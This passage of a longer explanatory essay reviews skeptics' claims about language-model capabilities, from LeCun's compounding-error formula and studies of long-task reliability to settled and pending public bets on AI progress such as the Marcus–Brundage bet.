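Kambhampati's claim still holds for models that answer directly, without writing out their reasoning first. GPT-4.1 solved none of the 360 problems with random names. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning under constraints in Bangla, no model that answered directly scored above 30.9%, while those that reasoned first scored 80.3% to 98.7%. The best direct answers came from a fairly small model, so model size may explain part of that gap.

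Gemini 3.1 Pro used long written reasoning to meet the challenge of producing correct plans. It had no tools and still generated one token at a time, but it matched a competition-winning planner even on renamed problems, where both failed about a third of the time. Kambhampati can fairly say that companies had to add something to the models he was describing, and that his footnote had excluded written-out steps from his claim. The result therefore refutes the broad claim that autoregressive models can't plan by themselves, but not his narrower argument about models that answer directly.

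Later evidence narrows the claim that models can't check plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a way for models to improve their plans by criticizing them, without an outside checker. Models also need to catch some of their own mistakes to complete plans with hundreds of steps. But there is much less evidence on whether the newest models can reliably judge a plan they are given.

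Kambhampati was right that pairing a language model with a plan checker would work, and such pairs score close to perfect on large Blocksworld problems. Whether this counts as a language model planning is a separate dispute. His point that a language model alone cannot guarantee a correct plan also still holds, because even the best model can present a wrong plan as correct, while a sound checker will reject it.

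## 2023: LeCun's argument that errors compound

LeCun's best-known argument is that errors compound. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token carries some risk of a mistake, so he argued that a long enough answer is almost certain to go wrong. He presented this at a debate at New York University in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

LeCun's argument combines a formula, a claim about how today's models behave, and a claim that only a different architecture can solve the problem. The formula can be right even if both claims are wrong.

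### The formula

LeCun also posted the argument on Twitter, and a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), quotes the post. He let e be the probability that a token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". Each branch of this tree is a continuation that can still end in a correct answer.

The first token stays in the tree with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, the second does too, so both stay in with probability (1 − e)². If an answer that leaves the tree never returns, all n tokens have to stay in:

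P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose a model makes one such error per thousand tokens, so e = 0.001. Then:

- for 1,000 tokens, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- for 10,000 tokens, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

LeCun accepted that training could make e smaller, but wrote that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". If e falls to 0.0001, the chance of a correct 10,000-token answer rises to 37%, but a 100,000-token answer is then as unlikely to be correct as the 10,000-token one was before. He concluded that language models would have to stop being autoregressive while staying just as fluent.

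He has since repeated the argument. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman he again called the models doomed, although he said that independence was a strong assumption. The trade publication PPC Land reported that his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025 gave the same formula and added, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)". In Paris in July 2026 he made the broader claim that language models would not lead to real intelligence.

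### What the formula assumes

The algebra is correct, so whether the argument is sound depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and errors are never corrected.

The first is unrealistic because some tokens matter far more than others. In a mathematical proof, a bad choice of method ruins the argument, while "therefore" and "so" are interchangeable. Suppose an answer of 10,000 tokens contains 200 real decisions, each with an error rate of 0.001, and the model makes no mistakes elsewhere. The chance that the whole answer is correct is then 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A later draft, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026), cites evidence that performance collapses as the number of steps a problem combines increases, not as the number of tokens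 does.

The argument also depends on errors being independent. Suppose a model makes no errors in half its answers, because the subject is easy, and has an error rate of 0.002 per token in the other half. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but about 50% of its 10,000-token answers are correct, compared with 0.005% if errors were independent. Real errors cluster like this. On Google's benchmark of easy questions, the best model made most of its mistakes on a few questions that it got wrong every time.

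The most important assumption is that nothing repairs an error. Sawtell-Rickson tested it informally by giving Meta's Llama 3 the false opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued, "Wait, no that's not true", and named Facebook. It sometimes carried on with the wrong company instead, but even one recovery shows that an autoregressive model can correct an error.

If a model repairs 99% of its errors, only one in a hundred does lasting damage. The rate of 0.001 becomes 0.00001, and the chance of a correct 10,000-token answer rises from 0.005% to:

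0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

This still falls toward zero eventually, because some errors are permanent. Miranda proposes a model in which none are. At each token, an answer that is on course goes off course with probability e, and one that is off course returns with probability r. In the long run, the chance of being on course settles at:

r / (e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, that is about 99%, however long the answer gets. Miranda wants to test whether this fits real systems' results better than LeCun's formula does, particularly for systems with a program that checks each step. His post has no results yet.

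The formula therefore holds under its assumptions, but it doesn't describe a system that can notice and correct its mistakes.

### Voting on every step

A procedure outside the model can also correct its errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In Apple's study, models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

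They made a separate call to a model for every move. Each call received the method, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. For each step, the program collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), voting picks the right one with probability:

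pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the error rate per step falls from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The table compares the chance of getting every step right under this scheme with the chances under LeCun's formula, with and without repair:

| | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing repaired | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 99% of errors repaired | 99% | 90% | 0.003% |
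| Voting with a lead of 3 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

LeCun is right that the error rate never reaches zero, even with voting. But requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote cuts the error rate by a large factor, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A much longer task therefore needs only slightly more votes per step.

In the actual run, the team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, fairly cheap non-reasoning model, and required a three-vote lead to accept each move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, although one step took 18 rounds of voting. The short calls also helped because, as *LEAD* (2026) explains, a model that sees only the current state can't be misled by mistakes in a long history.

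Voting requires some independence between a model's errors on repeated attempts at the same step. If the model makes the same mistake every time, that mistake wins the vote. When the team ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were wrong more often and tended to fail on the same steps.

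The task suited the method unusually well. People had supplied the strategy and divided the work into moves, and each move had one right answer, so the program could compare votes exactly. Voting on the next paragraph of a report would be much harder. The run shows that a system built from autoregressive calls can carry out a very long procedure, but not that it can devise the procedure itself.

### Errors within one long run

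Most systems don't split their work this finely, so it also matters how errors build up when a model keeps its whole history. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

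Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without intermediate work, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, got the whole task right less than half the time within 15 turns. If p is the accuracy per step, a constant error rate would put the 50% point at:

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model is 99% accurate on each turn and its errors are independent, its chance of making no errors falls to about 50% after 69 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which is worse than the constant accuracy LeCun assumed.

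Long inputs explain part of the decline. To look for another cause, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100, and larger models were just as susceptible. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect it occurs because a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

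By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The researchers suggest two explanations: these models are trained to reach the right result rather than to predict the most likely next token, and they work out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers.

The team also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without intermediate work, even very large models managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies at most about one unrepaired error per 10,000 additions. The task is easier than a real chain of decisions because the numbers can be added in any order.

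Under the same formula, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete 693 steps instead of 69 with a 50% chance of making no errors, even though the gain looks tiny on an ordinary test. Sinha and colleagues therefore see the exponent as a reason to keep improving the models that LeCun would give up on.

### Success on longer tasks

The best evidence for LeCun's argument came from agents doing realistic work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimates how long its test tasks take a skilled person and measures how often agents succeed at them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

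The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord noticed a simple pattern in METR's first 170 tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he showed that the results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. If t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, then:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts that it would succeed at about 24% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour ones. Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. He also noted that people's success seemed to fall more slowly on long tasks.

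However, the fit was only approximate. If the risk of failure were constant, the horizon for 80% success would be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a ratio between a sixth and a quarter. METR's researchers also read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while an older GPT-4 tended to repeat whatever hadn't worked.

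In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)ᶜ)

Here λ sets the time scale. If c is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and if c is below 1, the risk appears to fall as the task goes on. The estimate of c was around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant risk would succeed 6% of the time, compared with 20% for an agent with c = 0.6.

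That may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, although it looked like good news for autoregressive models. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, agents will mostly fail the hard ones early, and the long tasks they complete will mostly be easy. The overall curve then flattens even if the risk of failure within each task is constant or rising, as in the example of the model with easy and hard subjects. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't rule out a rising risk within tasks, however precise the measurements.

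Zhao then tested the question directly with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times each. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step problem. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when Zhao doubled its problems from 48 to 96 steps.

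So a longer task can make each step harder, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow for. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports that agents' failure rates accelerate over long runs, with success collapsing in as few as 16 steps when agents direct their own work. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and posed the remaining 24 steps as a new problem, its error rate fell back to the level of a short problem. Both of Zhao's models are fairly small, and neither was working as an agent.

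Agents can now do much longer tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. A year earlier, the best model's horizon had been 59 minutes, on a smaller set of tasks. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

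Minutes of human work may not be a good measure of the number of chances to fail, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes, although difficulty rose steadily outside that range. If each minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, a 30-minute task would have 15 times as many chances to fail as a two-minute one.

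LeCun's claim about how models behave therefore holds only in a narrower form. Agents still succeed less often on longer tasks, and they are reliable only on tasks much shorter than the ones they can sometimes do. But their success rates don't closely follow his formula, and they now start to fall at tasks that take people hours instead of minutes.

### Whether the architecture has to go

LeCun said that only a major redesign could fix the problem, and in 2023 he specified that the models themselves would have to stop being autoregressive. He could argue that training models to reason at length, or surrounding them with voting programs, is a redesign of the whole system. But GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini both still write one token at a time, and they got through thousands of additions and a million moves. Compounding errors can therefore be controlled without abandoning autoregressive models, at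 least for tasks with clear steps.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) makes a better argument against the way these models learn. It points out that LeCun's formula concerns mistakes a model makes while writing. If the model has learned the right next steps, a program that checks its work and backtracks can in principle correct those mistakes, but no checker can do that if training never taught the model to plan.

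They found such a case in a very simple puzzle. Several paths lead from a starting point, and only one reaches the goal. The model reads a shuffled list of the links between points and must write out the correct path. Working backward from the goal makes this easy, because only one link leads into each point.

After training on up to 200,000 examples, the models had learned the training set perfectly. But on new puzzles of the same shape they did no better than chance, or about 20% with five paths. They failed because next-token training shows the model the correct answer so far, so from the second step on it can predict each point by looking up the next link, regardless of where the path ends. Only the first step requires finding the goal, and that step gives the model too little to learn from. When the researchers started a model down a wrong path, it nearly always followed that path to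 the end.

The models learned the puzzle when the researchers had them write the path backward, still one token at a time, so producing one token at a time wasn't the obstacle. Hiding the correct answer during training, which forced the models to predict several tokens ahead, also worked on some of the easier puzzles. These results support changing how models are trained, particularly for tasks that require looking ahead, but they came from small models that weren't trained to reason before answering.

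LeCun's preferred alternatives include energy-based models, which give a whole answer one score instead of choosing one token at a time. Miranda explains that this makes an answer's probability much harder to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an autoregressive model needs 50 million token scores to assign a probability to a 1,000-token answer. An energy-based model would have to add up scores for every possible answer of that length, and the number of possible answers has about 4,700 digits. Researchers can avoid the sum if they only need to compare answers. A proof checker already judges the output of ordinary language models in a similar way, by accepting or rejecting a complete proof.

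World models, the other part of LeCun's program, can also accumulate errors when they predict how the world will change one step at a time, as Sawtell-Rickson notes. In his 2025 slides, LeCun proposed planning at several levels, so that someone traveling from New York to Paris first chooses a route and a means of transport and deals with obstacles along the way later. That shortens each chain of predictions, but a language model can also make an outline before filling in the details.

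## 2022 to 2025: Bets and forecasts that have come due

LeCun's argument has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong just because a date has passed. Other skeptics have set dates for their predictions, and some have bet money on them. Two of the three bets below are settled. The third runs until 2029, but the skeptic changed his mind within months.

### Five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had retried Marcus's prompts on GPT-3, wrote that DALL-E 2's trouble with combining objects would probably go away within a few months. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, saying that the system lacked "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

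They bet $100, on terms reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator five prompts, which asked for:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
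- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

These terms didn't require much reliability. If a generator gets each picture right only 10% of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is:

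1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Its chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is then about 77%.

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had tried the prompts on Google's Imagen, replacing the people with robots because Imagen would not generate images of people. He thought it had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts.

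Alexander's readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had ten raters judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split evenly on the best llama, partly because its bell looked more like a globe. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures, and in the answers it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Alexander withdrew his claim because only the cat had clearly passed.

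Metaculus forecasters were also too optimistic. They put the chance of a yes at 90% on *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), with Surge AI's Edwin Chen as the judge. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) that DALL-E 3 passed only two of the five prompts. It got the cat prompt right in nine pictures out of ten and the farmer prompt in two, but failed every time on the other three. Midjourney, a rival generator, got none of its 50 pictures right.

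GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on 1 June 2025, each on the first try. A generator that was right half the time would get all five right about 3% of the time, so the result was much better than the terms required. Gwern ruled that Alexander had "clearly won", and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had, without consulting him, adjusted the terms to suit the models' limitations, claimed victory and then retracted the claim. Alexander agreed that this was bad behavior and apologized in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

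The challenge as worded has therefore been met. Vitor's broader claim, that truly solving the problem would take something close to general intelligence, is harder to score. GPT-4o still failed when Alexander put a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, a raven and a key into one prompt, and Marcus objected that the bet didn't show mastery of compositionality.

### Six economics exams

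Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm in January 2023. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their students, so Caplan took the result as a sign that enthusiasts were showing off only the best output. He also relied on a base rate, estimating in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

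Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, thought even a D was remarkable, since computers could barely make sense of English ten years earlier. He challenged Caplan to a bet. Caplan had won his last 24 bets, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. Barnett, who paid his $500 in advance, wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one.

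OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later, in March 2023. Barnett gave it the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed and graded its answers strictly, as Caplan would. It scored 66 points, and 60 was enough for an A. One of Caplan's readers then ran the exam again, and Caplan graded it. This time GPT-4 scored 73 points, and only three students had done better.

GPT-4 was less consistent than those scores suggest. One question was whether a selfish student should be more eager to stay in school after learning that many people can't get education loans. The expected answer was yes, because the shortage of loans keeps the returns to education high. GPT-4 answered yes in Barnett's run and no in Caplan's. In both runs it also got wrong a basic supply-and-demand question about what happens to mechanics' wages when the government starts licensing the trade.

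In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he concluded. He didn't concede the bet, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck.

A short calculation shows how far he had moved. If an AI gets an A on each exam with probability p, and the exams are independent, Barnett's chance of winning is:

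6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

If A's and B's were equally likely, Barnett's chance of winning would be about 11%. Caplan's revised estimate of Barnett's chance was 85% to 90%, which corresponds to an A about nine times out of ten.

Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his blog post about the exam. Friends assured him it didn't, but he also gave GPT-4 a midterm from a new course. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. This test is the best evidence of the three because he had never published an exam for that course.

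Caplan did the grading for his own bet with money and a winning streak at stake, so his A's are more convincing than Barnett's. The bet stays open until 2029, but Caplan's forecast about grades has already failed, by about six years.

### Seven events before 2026

Nine months before he challenged Caplan, Barnett was the one expecting slower progress. In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu thought this was greatly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven events and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026. They also offered a version that ran to 2030, at three to one in their favor.

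Neither man was a deep-learning skeptic in the way Marcus is. Barnett's doubts were about speed. He expected AI to pass all these tests well before it could transform the world, and thought there was a "huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against their $500 for the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500 for the 2030 one. Here is how the events stood when the first deadline arrived:

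| Event, shortened | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Averages were well above 80%, but the terms required it in every subject |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ calculations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Unclear, because it depends on a cost estimate |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Happened in 2024 |
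| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, with one attempt each | Unclear |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Happened in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Had not happened |
| Tesla's self-driving system making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No suitable figures from Tesla |

The mathematics benchmark was the first to trouble Barnett. The best published score on MATH was 6.9% when he made the offer, and less than three months later Google's Minerva scored over 50%. He then downloaded the problems and found that many only required putting numbers into a formula. He also realized that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. A specialized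 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90% on MATH in 2024.

That result was open to challenge, because the bet's terms excluded models that had trained on the test problems. One commenter cited evidence that models did worse on MATH problems when the numbers were changed, a possible sign that they had trained on the originals. Another replied that changing the numbers often makes a problem harder for anyone.

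Contamination is much less of a concern at the Olympiad, which sets six new problems every year. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad.

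Barnett and Besiroglu would lose their bet if any two of the seven events happened, but both conceded before that was settled. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, when none of the events had clearly happened. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

In a retrospective, Barnett called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone who expected slow progress. Spending on training runs was already growing fast enough to reach $1 billion in time. The APPS tests sometimes accepted incorrect programs. He had meant the Tesla condition to represent human-level driving, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. The only prediction he still thought fundamentally right was about the dishwashing robot, and household robots have made much slower progress.

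### Marcus against Musk

Some forecasts turned out better for the skeptics. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus wrote in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't take the bet.

Marcus would have won the bet, because Musk's forecast was so ambitious that a single ordinary task on which people still did better would disprove it. By the end of 2025, AI systems could earn Olympiad gold but still failed at tasks that most office workers find trivial. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes one case in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

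### What Marcus expected from GPT-4

Marcus had published seven predictions about GPT-4 in December 2022, about three months before its release. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown", but expected the old weaknesses to remain. These are his predictions from *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, shortened:

1. It would still make silly errors that were hard to anticipate.
2. Its reasoning would be unreliable, and it wouldn't be safe to trust for medical advice.
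3. Hallucinations would be common and easy to induce.
4. Developers wouldn't be able to connect it reliably to databases or virtual assistants.
5. It wouldn't be a general intelligence. Without help it wouldn't beat Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, or drive a car reliably.
6. It wouldn't reliably follow human values.
7. Within a decade, the field would shift from enlarging language models to combining them with other techniques.

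The first three predictions were right. GPT-4 invented facts, made elementary mistakes on Caplan's exam and solved only about a third of Kambhampati's small block-stacking problems. The fifth and sixth were also right. The fourth is arguable, since developers soon connected GPT-4 to many other programs, but the connections often failed. The seventh runs until the end of 2032, so it's too early to score, although today's combinations of language models with code interpreters and proof checkers are a step in the direction Marcus expected.

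Five or six correct predictions out of six is a good record, and many people at the time expected much more of GPT-4. But most of these predictions were easy to satisfy. The first holds for any model that makes occasional errors in unexpected places, however much it has improved. Marcus mainly predicted that GPT-4 would still have faults, while Caplan had predicted how well a model would do. Caplan's A's don't contradict Marcus, who also expected GPT-4 to solve many of the individual questions in older tests.

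### Marcus's lists for 2024 and 2025

In *Review of past predictions*, written at the start of 2025, Marcus thought nearly all of his seven main predictions for 2024 were correct. GPT-5 had not arrived, hallucinations remained unsolved, companies were in a price war, and profits from AI models were modest. He allowed "a possible asterisk" for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024. This exception is important because o3 had just met the challenge of Chollet's first set of puzzles, which showed that progress had not stalled despite the absence of GPT-5.

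He also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round, but it then raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion.

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, marking 17 as high confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 as correct. That seems roughly fair, since artificial general intelligence didn't arrive, models still hallucinated, AI replaced few radiologists and far less than 10% of the workforce, and driverless taxis ran in only a modest number of cities.

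Marcus predicted that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but unreliable, except perhaps in "very narrow use cases". Newport reports that coding agents such as Claude Code had no equivalent for other kinds of work in 2025. Marcus was right about most office work, but programming is a large field to count as a very narrow use case.

More than half of Marcus's high-confidence predictions were that an existing situation would continue. Such predictions are usually right over a single year, but they had some value in 2025, when Musk and others were promising sudden change. They would be better evidence for Marcus's theory of deep learning if he had also said how much improvement would prove him wrong.

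The predictions Marcus was less sure of did worse. He thought the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's rose sharply. With low confidence, he suggested there might be no "GPT-5 level" model, which he defined as a huge leap in every area "as judged by community consensus". OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Marcus called it underwhelming. It might not count under his definition, and nobody had agreed on how to measure the consensus.

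### What precise terms settled

Alexander and Vitor had fixed the prompts and the number of tries, yet people still argued for more than a year about whether a ball was red or a globe was a bell. More detailed wording might not have helped much, since someone would still have had to judge the pictures. Independent raters helped more, by stopping Alexander from winning too early when he and many forecasters were confident that he would. By June 2025 the pictures were good enough that hardly anyone disputed them.

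Caplan and Barnett avoided most of this trouble by using an existing grading system. Barnett marked GPT-4 more harshly than Caplan did, but both gave it an A. The terms of their bet were less clear about what the grade meant. One reader of Caplan's blog pointed out that passing exams isn't economically useful, and another said that schoolwork has little in common with the skills people need in their jobs.

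The list of seven events had the most detailed rules, including a method for adjusting computing costs for inflation, but these rules didn't prevent arguments either. When Britain announced £900 million for a supercomputer in March 2023, a commenter suggested that this might satisfy the $1 billion condition. Barnett replied that the condition meant the cost of a single training run, not the price of the machine. He was already thinking of paying early because he didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early".

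After the concession, one commenter argued that Barnett should now accept that dangerous AI could arrive between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that his timeline depended on the definition of artificial general intelligence. His estimate had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if the term meant high scores on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant a radical change in the human condition.

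Marcus's forecasts had no agreed thresholds or outside judge, and they used words open to interpretation, such as "reliable", "modest" and "hype", so he and his critics can score the same year very differently. He did put a number in one prediction for 2025, that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of the year. Marcus counts that prediction as correct and says that perhaps no system had solved any of the tasks.

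## 2024: The Marcus–Brundage bet on 2027, tasks of understanding, accuracy and code

The ten tasks in that bet go back to a challenge Marcus had issued two and a half years earlier. In the spring of 2022, Musk said on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, adapted from a list he had written with Davis:

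1. watch a movie and say accurately what is going on
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, including ones that go beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a non-expert
5. turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

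Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. According to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and others raised the pool to $500,000 within days. Musk didn't respond. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three. That fits the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence", but it made the challenge harder than the one he first published.

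### The terms of the bet

In December 2024, Brundage accepted an earlier deadline and a list of ten tasks, including four of the five from 2022. He and Marcus left out the fifth, cooking, and all other physical tasks because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. This helped Brundage, since household robots have made little progress.

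Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides who chooses where the $22,000 goes. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. Developers may tailor a system to some extent, within a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

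At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning for the bet to be fair. Early on, 54 forecasters gave him 17%, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If AI has the same chance p of managing each task, and the tasks are independent, his chance of winning is:

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The forecasters' 17% then corresponds to a 60% chance on each task, and Brundage's 91% to an 89% chance. But some tasks are much harder than others. Three of them require books, screenplays and scientific discoveries good enough to win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Brundage needs at least one of those three to win, because the other seven tasks aren't enough.

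In September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". For the first six tasks, he is right if a task counts only when a system can do all of it reliably. But systems can now do a substantial part of each, so the verdict on all six is "narrowed", with stronger evidence for some than for others:

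| Task, shortened | On the 2022 list? | What nobody has clearly shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film | Yes, in an easier form | A reliable account of a whole film, including its jokes |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Yes | Reliable answers about what the book only implies |
| 3. Write obituaries of New York Times quality | No | Writing that good, with facts from reliable sources |
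| 4. Learn a new video game within hours | No | The same success with almost any game |
| 5. Write legal briefs without inventing cases | No | Consistently sound arguments |
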